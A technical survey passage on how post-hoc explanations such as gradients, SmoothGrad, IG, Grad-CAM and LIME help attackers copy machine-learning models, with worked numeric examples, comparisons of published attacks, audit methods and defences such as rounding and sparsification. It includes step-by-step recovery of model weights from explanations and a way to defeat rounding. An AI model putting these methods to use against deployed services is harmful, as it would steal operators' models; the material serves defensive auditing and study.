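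If the service takes absolute values, it returns (2, 2, 2). Division now gives (2, 1, 0.5), but the signs are unknown, which leaves eight possible combinations. If the service also scales the largest value to 1, it returns (1, 1, 1), which suggests to a customer that the three features matter equally. After division the attacker has (1, 0.5, 0.25), and so still knows that the magnitudes of the weights are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1.

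The attacker can recover the rest with three score queries. The score at (0, 0, 0) is 0, so the model has no constant term. The score at (1, 0, 0) is 2, which gives the first weight and the scale, so the other two weights are 1 and 0.5 in size. The score at (0, 1, 1) could be 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.5, depending on their signs. The model returns −0.5, so the second weight is negative and the third is positive.

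With three features this saves no queries, because four score queries would reveal the model without any explanation, but the saving grows with the number of features. An attacker who knows the sizes of the weights can choose an input whose features contribute 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to the score, so that every combination of signs gives a different total. Finding ten signs per query requires scores accurate to about one part in a thousand. At that rate, a model with 784 features would need about 80 score queries to recover the signs, scale and constant, compared with 785 without the map. A map rounded to 256 levels gives less exact sizes, so each query can reveal fewer signs.

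The method is less useful against a neural network, where the attacker must stay inside one linear region and repeat the work for every gradient. But the sizes of the gradient's entries are useful even without their signs. *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations* (Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) tested this with attacks that alter an image until the model misclassifies it. These attacks estimate the gradient from scores along random directions, as DFME does. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, signed gradient, SmoothGrad and IG maps reduced the number of queries by a factor of more than ten. Absolute values reduced it by a factor of three to five, because the attacker could take larger random steps on the pixels that mattered more.

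In theory, the gain should be about three if the gradient's entries follow a bell curve. In that case, the squared cosine between a random direction and the gradient averages about 1/d, or about 3/d if the attacker scales the step in each coordinate by the size of the matching gradient entry. A data-free attacker could scale steps the same way.

### Integrated Gradients in a deep network

The path from the baseline crosses many regions in a deep network, so dividing by the input gives an average slope. The 2022 follow-up to *MEGEX* tries to recover the slope at x itself from two explained queries, one at x and one slightly further along the same line:

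(IG((1 + α)x) − IG(x)) / α

The two paths differ only in their last stretch, so the difference should depend on the gradient near x. The paper equates the result with ∇ₓf(x), but with a baseline of zero it is x ⊙ ∇ₓf(x). In the linear model above with α = 0.1, for example, the maps are (2.2, −2.2, 2.2) and (2, −2, 2), so the formula gives (2, −2, 2) instead of the weights. The attacker has to divide by the input again, or every entry at a negative pixel value will have the wrong sign.

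The fixed number of steps can also give the attacker the wrong slope. Suppose f(x) = max(x − 1.2, 0) and the server averages the slope over two steps. At x = 2, it samples the slope at 1 and 2, finds 0 and 1, and returns 2 × 0.5 = 1. At x = 2.02, it samples at 1.01 and 2.02, finds the same slopes, and returns 1.01. The formula then gives 1, and dividing by the input gives 0.5, although the true slope is 1. The second query added no information about the slope because neither sample point crossed the boundary at x = 1.2.

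An attacker can get around this if the service lets callers set the number of steps, as Google's does. If the attacker asks for three steps at x = 3, the server samples 1, 2 and 3 and returns 3 × 2/3 = 2. Subtracting the earlier answer of 1 leaves only the contribution of the new point at 3. Dividing that by the spacing between points, which is 1, gives the correct slope there. This assumes the server spaces its points evenly and includes the last one.

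The experiments used 50 steps and α = 10⁻⁸. They ran in PyTorch, which uses 32-bit numbers by default. At that precision, 1 + 10⁻⁸ rounds to exactly 1, so both queries had the same input unless the researchers switched to 64 bits. The researchers attribute the poor results to the small linear regions of deep networks, and say their earlier work recovered gradients from networks of up to four layers but struggled with ResNet-18. Either way, their results for IG test this recovery formula as much as the format.

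### Processed gradients in two kinds of attack

Milli and colleagues repeated their main gradient-matching experiments with SmoothGrad, using the settings that produced the clearest maps. The results were practically the same as with raw gradients on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so SmoothGrad maps also reduce the number of queries an attacker needs by a factor of ten to a thousand.

The 2022 follow-up to *MEGEX* set σ to 10% of the input's range and varied the number of copies. After 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached about 60% accuracy with 25 copies and about 40% with one or ten. It also reached about 40% with IG, which needed two explained queries to recover each gradient. In the 2021 experiments, DFME reached about 81% with the same number of queries and no explanations, so the attacker would have done better without these maps.

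A slightly smoothed slope is still a good training target for gradient matching. MEGEX is more sensitive to smoothing because its generator depends on the difference between the two models' slopes, which shrinks as the surrogate improves. If the target's slope is 5 and the surrogate's is 4.8, the difference is 0.2. If SmoothGrad returns 4.6 for the target, the difference appears to be −0.2 and the generator moves in the wrong direction. DFME's estimates are much rougher, but their errors are random and tend to cancel over many updates. Much of SmoothGrad's error doesn't cancel, because it comes from averaging slopes over nearby inputs.

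On Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, where even raw gradients gave no clear advantage, processed gradients did less harm. SmoothGrad did about as well as raw gradients on both, though slightly worse on Fashion-MNIST when it used only one copy. IG worked on SVHN but failed on Fashion-MNIST, where its surrogate became slightly less accurate after about 1.5 million queries. Oksuz and colleagues describe both formats as useful on these two data sets, which is more than the 2022 results support.

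### Six formats on four data sets

Quan and colleagues ran the widest comparison. Their attacker knew the target's architecture and had some of its training inputs, without the labels. The surrogate learned to match both the target's predictions and its maps, by minimising

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖ + α · ‖Ê(x) − E(x)‖

where E and Ê are the two models' maps and α is between 0 and 1. The formats were the gradient, SmoothGrad, IG, Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. For LIME, the attacker trained the surrogate on the predictions of LIME's linear formula instead of matching the map.

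The experiments measured the gap between the target's test accuracy and the surrogate's, which isn't the same as fidelity. On CIFAR-10, an attacker without explanations needed 10,000 queries to narrow the gap to 25 points. Gradients and guided backpropagation cut the number of queries by 84%, to about 1,600. On MNIST, an attacker using LIME matched the target's accuracy after 1,000 queries, about 90% fewer than without explanations. Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad also did well on MNIST.

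The other two data sets gave different results. On a set of Covid images, gradients, guided backpropagation and LIME made the surrogate worse, but Grad-CAM narrowed the gap from 42 points to 30 at 2,000 queries. On HAR, a set of time series, only Grad-CAM helped, and only slightly.

Quan and colleagues link these differences to the map's mean square value, (1/n) · Σ Eᵢ², which measures how large its entries are.

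| Data set | Mean square, gradient | Mean square, Grad-CAM | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 84% fewer queries with gradients |
| MNIST | 0.075 | 0.072 | About 90% fewer with LIME |
| Covid | 0.0022 | 0.047 | Worse with gradients, better with Grad-CAM |
| HAR | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.21 | Slightly better with Grad-CAM only |

The paper calls the correlation strong but gives no coefficient, and Grad-CAM is an obvious exception in the table. Its mean square was higher on HAR than on MNIST, but it hardly helped the attacker on HAR. The analysis also omits LIME, although it was one of the best formats on MNIST.

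The mean square is a poor measure of information, because a service that multiplied every map by 1,000 would raise it a millionfold without revealing anything new. Small values do affect this particular loss, since a map with tiny entries contributes almost nothing to training if α can't exceed 1. An attacker could use a larger α, so the weak results on Covid and HAR may partly reflect the choice of weighting.

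Small gradients also have a real effect, because rounding can erase them. Quan and colleagues suggest that the models for Covid and HAR had overfitted, which makes gradients small in the same way as the confident scores described earlier. A mean square of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ corresponds to a typical entry of about 0.00003, which a service that rounds to four decimals would return as zero, and no choice of α can recover the lost value.

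### Training the surrogate to reproduce the map

Quan and colleagues use a loss that trains the surrogate to reproduce the saliency map directly, without first converting the map into a gradient. This extends gradient matching to formats such as Grad-CAM, as long as the attacker can compute the same kind of map on the surrogate and differentiate it with respect to the surrogate's weights. Standard LIME meets this condition if the attacker holds the altered images fixed, because its least-squares weights are then a linear function of the model's scores, although Quan and colleagues say that LIME doesn't. The surrogate then has to process every altered image at each training step.

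DTMEA, one of several attacks on image classifiers that use this idea, trains one surrogate to predict both the target's answer and its map (Yan, Hou and colleagues, *Towards explainable model extraction attacks*, 2022). According to Oksuz and colleagues, the map added at most 1.25 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100, across four explanation methods. They consider this a relatively clean comparison because the surrogate has the same design with and without the map. These gains don't show how many queries the map saves, because a one-point gain can take many extra queries to match without the map when accuracy is close to its limit, but few when it is still rising quickly.

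*Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2023) presents DMEAE, which adds an explanation loss to an attack that generates its own images. DMEAE used Grad-CAM or LIME maps from a ResNet-34 to train a ResNet-18, and it beat DFME on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Coarse maps can therefore apparently help an attacker who has no real data. Random noise in the maps hardly weakened the attack. DMEAE learns from the maps directly, so it doesn't need the precise input gradients that MEGEX uses.

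XaMEA combines predictions and maps similarly. Oksuz and colleagues report that it also gained most on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and that part of the gain remained when the service returned no explanation.

### Matching only the order

Rescaling a map's values to fit a colour range doesn't protect against an attacker who needs only the order of those values. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents EGSteal, an attack on graph neural networks, which classify objects made of connected nodes. The target networks classified molecules, whose nodes are atoms, and returned an importance score for each atom.

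Different models and explainers produce scores on different scales, so EGSteal compares atoms in pairs. If the target ranks atom i above atom j, the loss for that pair is

−log σ(Êᵢ − Êⱼ)

where σ is the sigmoid function and Êᵢ and Êⱼ are the surrogate's own scores. Suppose the target scores two atoms 0.9 and 0.3. If the surrogate gives them 7 and 5, the loss is 0.13. If it gives them 5 and 7, the loss is 2.13. The result would be the same if the service had stretched its scores to 255 and 0. Absolute values could defeat the comparison, because they can move a strongly negative atom to the top.

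EGSteal also uses the explanation to create training data without extra queries. It removes some of the least important atoms or changes their bonds, and assumes that the target's answer stays the same.

The attacker queried the target model with 12% of NCI109, a data set of molecules. EGSteal reached a fidelity of 85.99%, which is 11.59 points higher than the 74.40% reached by a surrogate trained only on predictions. That surrogate also lacked EGSteal's extra training data. The best of the other attacks without explanations reached 76.70%, 9.3 points below EGSteal.

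The gain over the prediction-only baseline depended heavily on the target's explainer. It was 11.59 points for Graph-CAM, 11.03 for the closely related Grad-CAM and 4.10 for gradients. PGExplainer and GNNExplainer, which look for the part of the graph that matters most, gave gains of 3.59 and 3.35 points. Ma and colleagues think Graph-CAM and Grad-CAM gave the largest gains because the surrogate also used Graph-CAM to compute its own scores. An attacker using another explainer might have found a different order.

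On two larger sets of molecules, EGSteal had lower fidelity than the best attack without explanations (95.54% against 97.56% on HIV, and 88.53% against 89.38% on Tox21). In both sets one class is rare, so a surrogate that always predicts the common class can have high fidelity. The 97.56% figure didn't vary between runs, which suggests that the surrogate in that attack did this. EGSteal was better at ranking molecules in the rare class above those in the common one, so fidelity alone is misleading here.

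### Why there is no fixed order of risk

The experiments put the formats in different orders.

| Experiment | Most useful to the attacker | Less useful, or harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Raw gradient and SmoothGrad equally | |
| Follow-up to *MEGEX*, CIFAR-10 | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad, IG |
| Quan and colleagues, MNIST | LIME, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad | |
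| Quan and colleagues, Covid | Grad-CAM | Gradient, guided backpropagation, LIME |
| Ma and colleagues, NCI109 | Graph-CAM, Grad-CAM | Gradient, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer |

The number of values a map returns doesn't predict how much it helps an attacker either. For a 224 by 224 image, Grad-CAM returns about 3,000 times fewer values than the gradient, but it was the only format that clearly helped on the Covid images.

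Oksuz and colleagues argue that a saliency map's usefulness to an attacker depends on how faithfully it preserves the optimisation signal, which is the information the attacker uses to decide which way to adjust the surrogate or the generator. Each attack needs a different signal. The exact attack on two-layer networks needs sharp jumps, which SmoothGrad blurs, but gradient matching can tolerate the blur. MEGEX needs the correct sign of a small difference, and EGSteal needs only the order of the scores.

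An operator can measure how much signal its saliency maps give a MEGEX-style attack without sending any queries. The operator trains a surrogate on the target's answers and saves it at several stages. At each stage, the operator computes the generator's gradient ∇ₓL twice, once from the raw gradients and once from the maps the service returns, after reversing any processing that an attacker could reverse. The operator then measures the cosine similarity between the two results. DFME shows that a cosine of 0.02 can be enough to train a generator if the errors are random. If the average cosine falls to zero or below as the surrogate improves, the map has stopped helping this attack.

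Grad-CAM and LIME don't provide an input gradient to compare, so the operator has to train surrogates with and without the maps. The operator should try more than one value of α before concluding that a format is harmless.

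## Measuring how much of the saving the explanation causes

Researchers usually compare an attack that uses saliency maps with an older one that doesn't, but the two often differ in other ways. The newer attack may choose better queries or start with more data, and either could cause part of the saving. An operator needs to know how much of the saving would disappear if the service returned no explanations.

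### One attack, run twice

In their 2026 systematisation, Oksuz and colleagues define what the explanation adds, its marginal gain, as

Δ_XAI = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

Here M is a measure of success such as fidelity, A is the attack, o is the prediction, e is the explanation, K is everything the attacker already has or knows, and Q is the query budget. The two terms differ only in e, so the operator runs the same attack twice, once with explanations and once without. If the surrogate reaches 85% fidelity with explanations and 65% without, the marginal gain is 20 percentage points.

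K includes the attacker's images, the surrogate's architecture and its starting weights. Starting weights already trained on other images help the attacker when those images resemble the target's. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that many don't report whether the surrogate began with such weights.

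Leaving out e is simple in gradient matching, where the operator drops one term of the loss. An attack that uses the explanation to choose its next query needs another way to choose, such as picking at random.

### A hypothetical audit

The numbers in this example are invented. An operator runs a ten-class classifier for 32 by 32 pixel colour images. Every query returns ten scores, and an explained query also returns the gradient of the winning class, which contains 3,072 numbers. The operator trains surrogates with and without the gradients, using the same images and starting weights, and measures each surrogate's fidelity.

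| Queries | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 40% | 52% | 65% | 78% | 85% | 90% |
| Scores and gradients | 65% | 78% | 85% | 88% | 90% | 91% |

The gradients add 20 points of fidelity at 2,000 queries but only one at 20,000. The saving in queries also varies with the target fidelity. With gradients, reaching 85% takes 2,000 queries instead of 10,000, a fivefold saving, while reaching 90% takes 10,000 instead of 20,000. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries and comparing the queries needed to reach a fixed fidelity.

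The one-point gap at 20,000 queries could be due to chance, because with 1,000 test images each fidelity measurement has a sampling error of about one point. The operator should use a larger test set and repeat the training with different images and starting weights.

Suppose the operator decides that a copy with 85% fidelity would do real harm. The service charges $1 per 1,000 predictions, or $3 per 1,000 predictions with explanations.

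| To reach 85% fidelity | Scores only | Scores and gradients | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 times fewer |
| Numbers returned | 100,000 | 6,164,000 | None (62 times more) |
| Price | $10 | $6 | 1.7 times cheaper |

The first row matters for a limit on queries. At 1,000 a day, the gradients shorten the attack from ten days to two.

The operator can use the second row to compare formats. If a coarse map of 49 numbers also cut the attack to 2,000 queries, the service would return only 118,000 numbers in total. Most of the gradient's detail would then help the attacker little, so removing it would give little protection.

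The price matters only relative to the cost of the attacker's alternatives. Shafran and colleagues calculate that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images through Amazon's labelling service would cost $2,400. An attack that takes 20 million queries is cheaper only if each query costs less than $0.00012, while one that takes 3,000 queries is cheaper at any price below $0.80 per query.

A fourth unit is the number of times the server runs the model. If LIME tests 1,000 altered versions of an input, one request causes about 1,000 runs. Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to state whether they count requests or model runs. An attacker would need roughly as many prediction queries as there are runs to compute the same LIME explanation without the service's help.

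The audit should also include the strongest attack that uses no explanations. Suppose such an attack, which also learns from images it never sends to the model, reaches 85% fidelity with 3,000 queries. Gradients still cut the first attack's queries by a factor of five, but withdrawing them would raise the number an attacker needs only from 2,000 to 3,000, because the attacker could switch to the stronger attack. If the stronger attack can also use gradients, the operator should test it with them.

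### Unfair comparisons

The comparison of MEGEX with a weak DFME baseline was unfair, and so is one in *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023). The paper presents an attack that copies models for tabular data using labels together with LIME or SHAP explanations. It reports that the attack copied a logistic regression model for Iris, a small set of flower measurements, with 100 queries, compared with 644 for equation solving. But Iris has only four features and three classes, so five queries that return precise scores would be enough to solve the equations. Isolating the effect of the explanation requires comparing the attack with a version that uses labels alone.

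The same comparison includes a decision tree that predicts income from census data. AUTOLYCUS used 1,000 queries and an earlier attack used 18,323, but the AUTOLYCUS copy agreed with the target on 93.7% of test inputs, while the earlier attack's copy agreed on all of them. Because the copies differ in fidelity, the 18-fold reduction in queries is weak evidence of how many queries an equally good copy would need.

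A change of method can have the same effect. Oksuz and colleagues give an example from membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a record was in the training data. A new attack used saliency maps to decide which parts of an image to alter, and also sent many altered copies of each image. A version without explanations still did much better than older attacks, so the maps caused only part of the improvement.

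Researchers also mix up accuracy and fidelity, which is agreement with the target model. *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2024) lists the same ten results as test accuracy in one table and as agreement with the target in another. The choice of measure changes the size of the gain. With 10,000 bird photographs, the paper's attack beat one rival by 1.5 points in accuracy and by 5.7 points in agreement.

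Oliynyk and colleagues recommend comparing two attacks only when they assume the same knowledge of the target's data, outputs and architecture. They distinguish 24 combinations of these assumptions, and none appears in more than 11 of the 47 papers. They also separate the query budget from the number of queries an attack needs. An attack with a budget of 20 million queries may stop improving long before it has used them all.

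### AUTOLYCUS with its parts removed

In *CUTPURSE*, Magara and colleagues tested AUTOLYCUS as the formula requires. AUTOLYCUS starts with one to five example inputs per class. It queries an input and uses the explanation to pick the three most influential features. It then creates new inputs that each differ from the old one in a single feature, queries those and repeats the process until the budget runs out. Finally, it trains the copy, a surrogate model, on all the answers.

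LIME also supplies values to try. For tabular data, it sorts each numerical feature's values into bins and returns the edges of the bin that contains the input's value. In one example from a crop data set, the input had a humidity of 91.71, and AUTOLYCUS created a new input with a humidity of 88.49, just below the bin's lower edge. SHAP returns no edges, so with SHAP the attack moves each feature by a fixed step.

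Magara and colleagues trained five kinds of model (logistic regression, naive Bayes, k-nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests) on each of six data sets, which gave 30 targets. The attack could make up to 1,000 queries per target, or 100 for a small set of breast cancer records. In the main tests, they retrained every target on ten different splits of the data and started each version of the attack from the same inputs.

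The researchers first replaced the explanation's ranking of features with a random choice. On average, random choice gave slightly higher fidelity, by 0.16 percentage points for SHAP and 0.64 for LIME, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance. The ranking helped against some targets. With SHAP on a set of mushroom records, it raised fidelity by 9.8 points for the decision tree but lowered it by 11.2 points for logistic regression. The researchers found no rule that predicts which targets the ranking helps against.

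Next they removed LIME's bin edges, so the attack moved each feature one unit from its current value instead of one unit beyond an edge. Fidelity was 6.66 points higher with the edges than without them on average, and 15 to 41 points higher on the crop data. Some of this gain may come from a weak control, because a one-unit step hardly changes a feature whose values run into the hundreds.

Finally, they let the attacker compute the edges. By default, LIME places them at the quartiles of its background data, the values below which a quarter, a half and three quarters of the data lie. Quartiles depend only on the data, not on the target model, so an attacker with similar data can estimate them. On the 12 targets where edges had clearly helped, the attacker's own edges scored 0.71 points higher than the service's, a difference that could again be due to chance. For logistic regression on the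 crop data, edges computed from one example per class added 40.7 points, compared with 40.9 for the service's. The attacker needed more data for a set of handwritten digits, where edges computed from two examples per class added 15.4 points for logistic regression, compared with 18.6 for the service's.

LIME can also use the target's predictions to choose edges. In that case, the attacker did about as well by using the predictions for two examples per class.

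CUTPURSE is also the name of an attack that combines these home-made edges with two established techniques and requests no explanations. One generates inputs far from those already queried. The other queries successive points between two inputs with different predicted classes to find where the prediction changes. The table gives the average fidelity over all 30 targets.

| Attack | Choice of features | Source of bin edges | Fidelity |
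|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOLYCUS without explanations | Random | None | 68.8% |
| AUTOLYCUS, service withholds edges | LIME's ranking | None | 69.6% |
| AUTOLYCUS as published | LIME's ranking | Service | 76.3% |
| AUTOLYCUS with home-made edges | Random | Attacker | 76.8% |
| CUTPURSE | Random | Attacker | 80.1% |

On the four data sets with continuous features, CUTPURSE beat the published attack by 7.0 points. It beat AUTOLYCUS by 16.3 points when the service withheld the edges, so withholding them would not have protected the target.

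The 7.0-point lead depends partly on step sizes, because CUTPURSE scales its steps to each feature and AUTOLYCUS, as published, doesn't. When Magara and colleagues gave AUTOLYCUS whichever step-size rule worked better for it on each target, the lead fell to 3.3 points. On purely categorical data, CUTPURSE did 2.5 points worse than AUTOLYCUS. With only 100 queries, it could fall behind even on continuous data, because it uses up to 55 of them on the two extra techniques. In the examples they report, it had caught up by 250 queries.

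The experiment didn't test gradients, neural networks or images. It also assumed that the service returns class probabilities and that the attacker has realistic starting inputs and trains the same kind of model as the target. The result for bin edges doesn't carry over to gradients, because a gradient depends on the target's weights. An attacker can't work it out from data alone and has to query the target to estimate it.

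### Explanations the attacker makes

Measuring a full gradient by finite differences takes 150,529 score queries for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Zhao and colleagues' attack, SPSG, needs fewer queries because it measures regions instead of pixels. It divides each image into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colour and texture, and applies finite differences to one colour channel of one superpixel at a time, so each extra query covers many pixels.

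The attack then keeps only the gradients that are more than half as large as the strongest of the same sign in the same colour channel. These form a coarse map, which the service never returned, and the attack uses it to train the surrogate by gradient matching. It averages the surrogate's pixel gradients over the same superpixels and adjusts the surrogate's weights until the averages agree with the map.

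SPSG used 132,000 queries for 10,000 bird photographs, or about 13 per image. With three colour channels per superpixel, that allows only about four superpixels per image. Elsewhere, the paper estimates that one image's gradient takes around a hundred queries, so 13 may be too low for other images. Using smaller superpixels, at 187 queries per image, raised agreement with the target slightly, from 60.7% to 63.2%. Dividing the image into a plain grid took 270 queries per image and reached only 21.7%, probably because the squares ignored the outlines of objects.

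With 20,000 bird photographs and 271,000 queries, SPSG reached 67.5% agreement. The best of the data-free attacks, which had the same number of real images to guide their generators, reached 58.4% with about a million queries. (The paper repeats many of its bird results under the name of another data set, which looks like a copying error, so its figures need some caution.)

The comparison with ordinary training is less favourable. The table shows results for a model that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. Knockoff, a standard attack, trains a surrogate on the target's outputs for unrelated photographs. SPSG used the same photographs as Knockoff.

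| Attack | Images | Queries | Agreement with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff | 10,000 | 10,000 | 31.1% |
| SPSG | 10,000 | 122,000 | 36.1% |
| SPSG | 15,000 | 179,000 | 38.1% |
| Knockoff | 20,000 | 20,000 | 39.6% |
| SPSG | 20,000 | 278,000 | 42.1% |

SPSG did better than Knockoff for the same number of images but much worse for the same number of queries. Knockoff with 20,000 queries beat SPSG with 179,000. Gradients that the attacker estimates are therefore useful when the attacker has few images but can make many queries.

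The attack also worked on a commercial service without using any explanations from it. Zhao and colleagues trained a flower classifier with Microsoft's Custom Vision, then attacked it with only an outsider's access. With 30,000 images, the SPSG surrogate reached 79.4% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for the best rival method and 86.3% for the target.

XaMEA also has variants for services that return no explanations. Oksuz and colleagues group these variants with attacks that derive an explanation from predictions or from a surrogate. The 2025 review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* also warns that attackers can use explanation methods against models that don't provide explanations.

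How much an operator gains by switching explanations off depends on what it would cost the attacker to replace them.

| Explanation withdrawn | Extra queries to replace it for one input |
|---|---|
| LIME's default bin edges | None, given a few examples per class |
| Gradients of superpixels | About 12 in the bird experiment |
| LIME weights from 1,000 altered inputs | About 1,000 |
| Full gradient of a 224 by 224 colour image | Up to 150,528, given precise scores |

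Switching off explanations therefore gives no protection in the first case and potentially a great deal in the last. But attackers don't have to reconstruct the missing explanations. In the hypothetical audit, reconstructing 2,000 gradients of 3,072 numbers each would take about six million queries, so the attacker would switch to the prediction-only attack, which needs 3,000. The protection is the difference in query count between the attack with explanations and whichever attack without them needs the fewest queries, whether or not that attack reconstructs explanations.

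### The data the attacker starts with

The attacker's data can matter more than any of these techniques. Shafran and colleagues isolated the effect of the data by giving attackers different shares of the target's own training inputs, without the labels. An attacker who sent only a randomly chosen tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images got a surrogate with 79.2% accuracy, and one who sent half got 92.1%, against 95.5% for the target. For a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, a tenth of the data gave 77.9% accuracy and half gave 81.9%, against 83.6% for the target.

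In the next test, the attackers could also add queries from other sources, such as photographs of house numbers. These queries helped a great deal when the attacker had only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, but added at most 1.4% when the attacker had half of them.

When attackers used only the target's training inputs, surrogates trained on the target's full scores, on its labels alone or on the true labels had nearly the same accuracy. Shafran and colleagues base their labelling argument on this result and add that the target is often not the cheapest source of labels.

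Shafran and colleagues didn't test explanations, and the smallest share of CIFAR-10 they tested, 1%, is 500 images. The large savings from gradient matching came with 10 to 100 images. In Srinivas and Fleuret's experiment, the benefit of gradients had disappeared by 100 images per class. These results suggest that explanations help most when the attacker has very few suitable images. An audit should therefore test several amounts of data, since one that gives the attacker thousands of training images could miss the benefit.

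The CUTPURSE experiments allow a rough comparison of how much the attacker's data and query strategy matter. When Magara and colleagues limited the attacker's starting inputs to 6 of the 17 crops or 4 of the 10 digits, fidelity fell by an average of 20.2 points across eight of the crop and digit targets. The two extra query techniques in CUTPURSE added 5.9 points on continuous data. The service's bin edges also became more useful when the attacker had so few classes. They outperformed the attacker's own by 5.4 points, so withholding them would have given some protection in that case.

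Related data also helps data-free attacks, which generate their own images. Zhao and colleagues gave five of these attacks 10,000 real images related to the target's task. The images showed bird species or indoor scenes that the target hadn't been trained to recognise. With them, the attacks needed roughly three to five times fewer queries and produced better copies. This saving is at least as large as the two- to fourfold saving estimated earlier for the explanations in MEGEX.

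Outsiders are more likely to have related images like these than a share of the training data. Yet Oliynyk and colleagues found no image-classifier attack that combined explanations with real images from outside the target's own data. There is therefore no published figure for the marginal gain when the training data are private but the subject is easy to photograph. An operator in this position should run the audit with images that an outsider could collect.

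## Returning less detail

If an audit shows that explanations save an attacker too many queries, the operator can keep providing them but with less detail. Each way of reducing the detail obstructs a different step of an attack, and most also make the explanations worse for honest users.

| What the service does | Attack step it obstructs | Cost to the user | Evidence on extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
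| Explains only the winning class | Combining the gradients of all classes, as in MEGEX | No account of why another class lost | A twofold saving remained in Srinivas and Fleuret's related experiment |
| Names the top few features | Matching the whole gradient | Many small influences disappear | Rankings gave no consistent help against tabular models |
| Merges pixels into regions | Finding the slope at single pixels | Fine detail disappears | Grad-CAM and LIME maps still helped several attacks |
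| Rounds the numbers | Measuring small slopes | Blank explanations for confident answers | No known test on gradients |
| Drops signs or scale | Choosing which way to adjust an input or a weight | No difference between evidence for and against | Order alone helped EGSteal; no known test of dropping signs |
| Adds noise | Reading a slope from one answer | Wrong explanations for people who ask once | Mixed results on coarse maps and counterfactuals |
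| Gives reasons in words | Computing any slope | Little sense of how much each factor counted | Tested on rule-based models |

Returning a saliency map for only the predicted class protects the model least near a decision boundary, where two classes tie. In a ReLU network, this boundary often passes through a linear region. If the service computes its maps from the gradients of logits, an attacker who queries both sides of the boundary within one region gets both classes' gradients for that region.

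### How much of the direction survives

Attacks such as MEGEX use the gradient mainly to decide which way to move, so its direction matters more than its exact values. Suppose a 32 by 32 colour image has a gradient whose 3,072 entries are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero. The table compares several reduced versions of this gradient with the full one by cosine similarity, where 1 means the direction is unchanged.

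| What the service returns | Numbers per image | Cosine with the full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Signs only | 3,072 signs | 0.80 |
| The largest tenth of the entries | 307 | 0.66 |
| The largest hundredth of the entries | 31 | 0.29 |
| Averages over blocks of 4 by 4 pixels | 192 | 0.25 |
| Every entry, with noise ten times its typical size | 3,072 | 0.10 |
| Sizes without signs | 3,072 | 0 |

DFME trained its generator on gradient estimates whose cosine with the true gradient was about 0.02, so 31 entries out of 3,072 could still be more than enough. Real gradients are smoother than those used for the table and cluster on objects, so the largest entries and the block averages would probably preserve more of the direction than the table shows. However, DFME's errors were random, while cutting entries distorts every answer in a similar way. The attacker can reduce this problem by cutting the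 surrogate's gradient in the same way before comparing the two.

The signs alone preserve most of the direction, while the sizes alone preserve none of it. A map that colors positive influence red and negative influence blue, without shading, could therefore help this kind of attack more than a detailed greyscale map of the sizes. Users who only want to see which parts of an image influenced a classifier lose little without the signs, but loan applicants need them to know whether their savings counted for or against them. Removing the signs also gives incomplete protection, since an attacker can recover them with score queries, as shown earlier for a linear model.

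Returning only feature names removes far more detail. There are 1,140 ways to choose three features out of 20, so three names carry about 10 bits of information, while 20 numbers at 32 bits each carry 640. Magara and colleagues point out that the gradient attacks exploit a direction in input space, which a ranking of features doesn't provide. This fits their results for rankings on tabular models.

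### Rounding

The service from the earlier example, which runs a logistic model with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and no constant, now rounds both the score and the gradient to three decimals. The attacker still divides the gradient by p(1 − p).

| Input | Score | Gradient returned | Weights the attacker computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 0) | 1.000 | (0.000, 0.000, 0.000) | None |
| (5, 5, 0) | 0.993 | (0.013, −0.007, 0.003) | (1.87, −1.01, 0.43) |
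| (5, 10, 0) | 0.500 | (0.500, −0.250, 0.125) | (2, −1, 0.5) |

Rounding erases the gradient where the model is nearly certain, but the attacker can query elsewhere. The input (0, 10, 0) scores 0.000, so the decision boundary lies between it and (10, 10, 0). Their midpoint, (5, 10, 0), happens to be exactly on the boundary. If it weren't, the attacker could get close enough by halving the interval a few more times. At the boundary, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so the error in each weight is at most twice the rounding step, or 0.002 here.

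Rounding the gradient to one decimal doesn't stop the attacker either, as long as the service returns the score to three decimals. At the boundary, the third gradient entry is 0.125, which the service returns as 0.1. The attacker raises the first feature until the returned entry drops to 0.0, which happens when the true entry is 0.05. Finding that point takes about ten halvings of the search interval. The score there is 0.887, so p(1 − p) is 0.100 and the third weight is 0.05 / 0.100 = 0.5.

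An attacker can recover detail lost to rounding by querying nearby inputs, because the gradient of a probability score changes smoothly with the input. In a ReLU network, the gradient of a logit is constant within each linear region, so querying other inputs in the same region doesn't recover the lost detail. Rounding therefore protects the model more when the explainer differentiates logits. But the logit gradient doesn't shrink when the model is confident, so the attacker no longer has to look for uncertain inputs.

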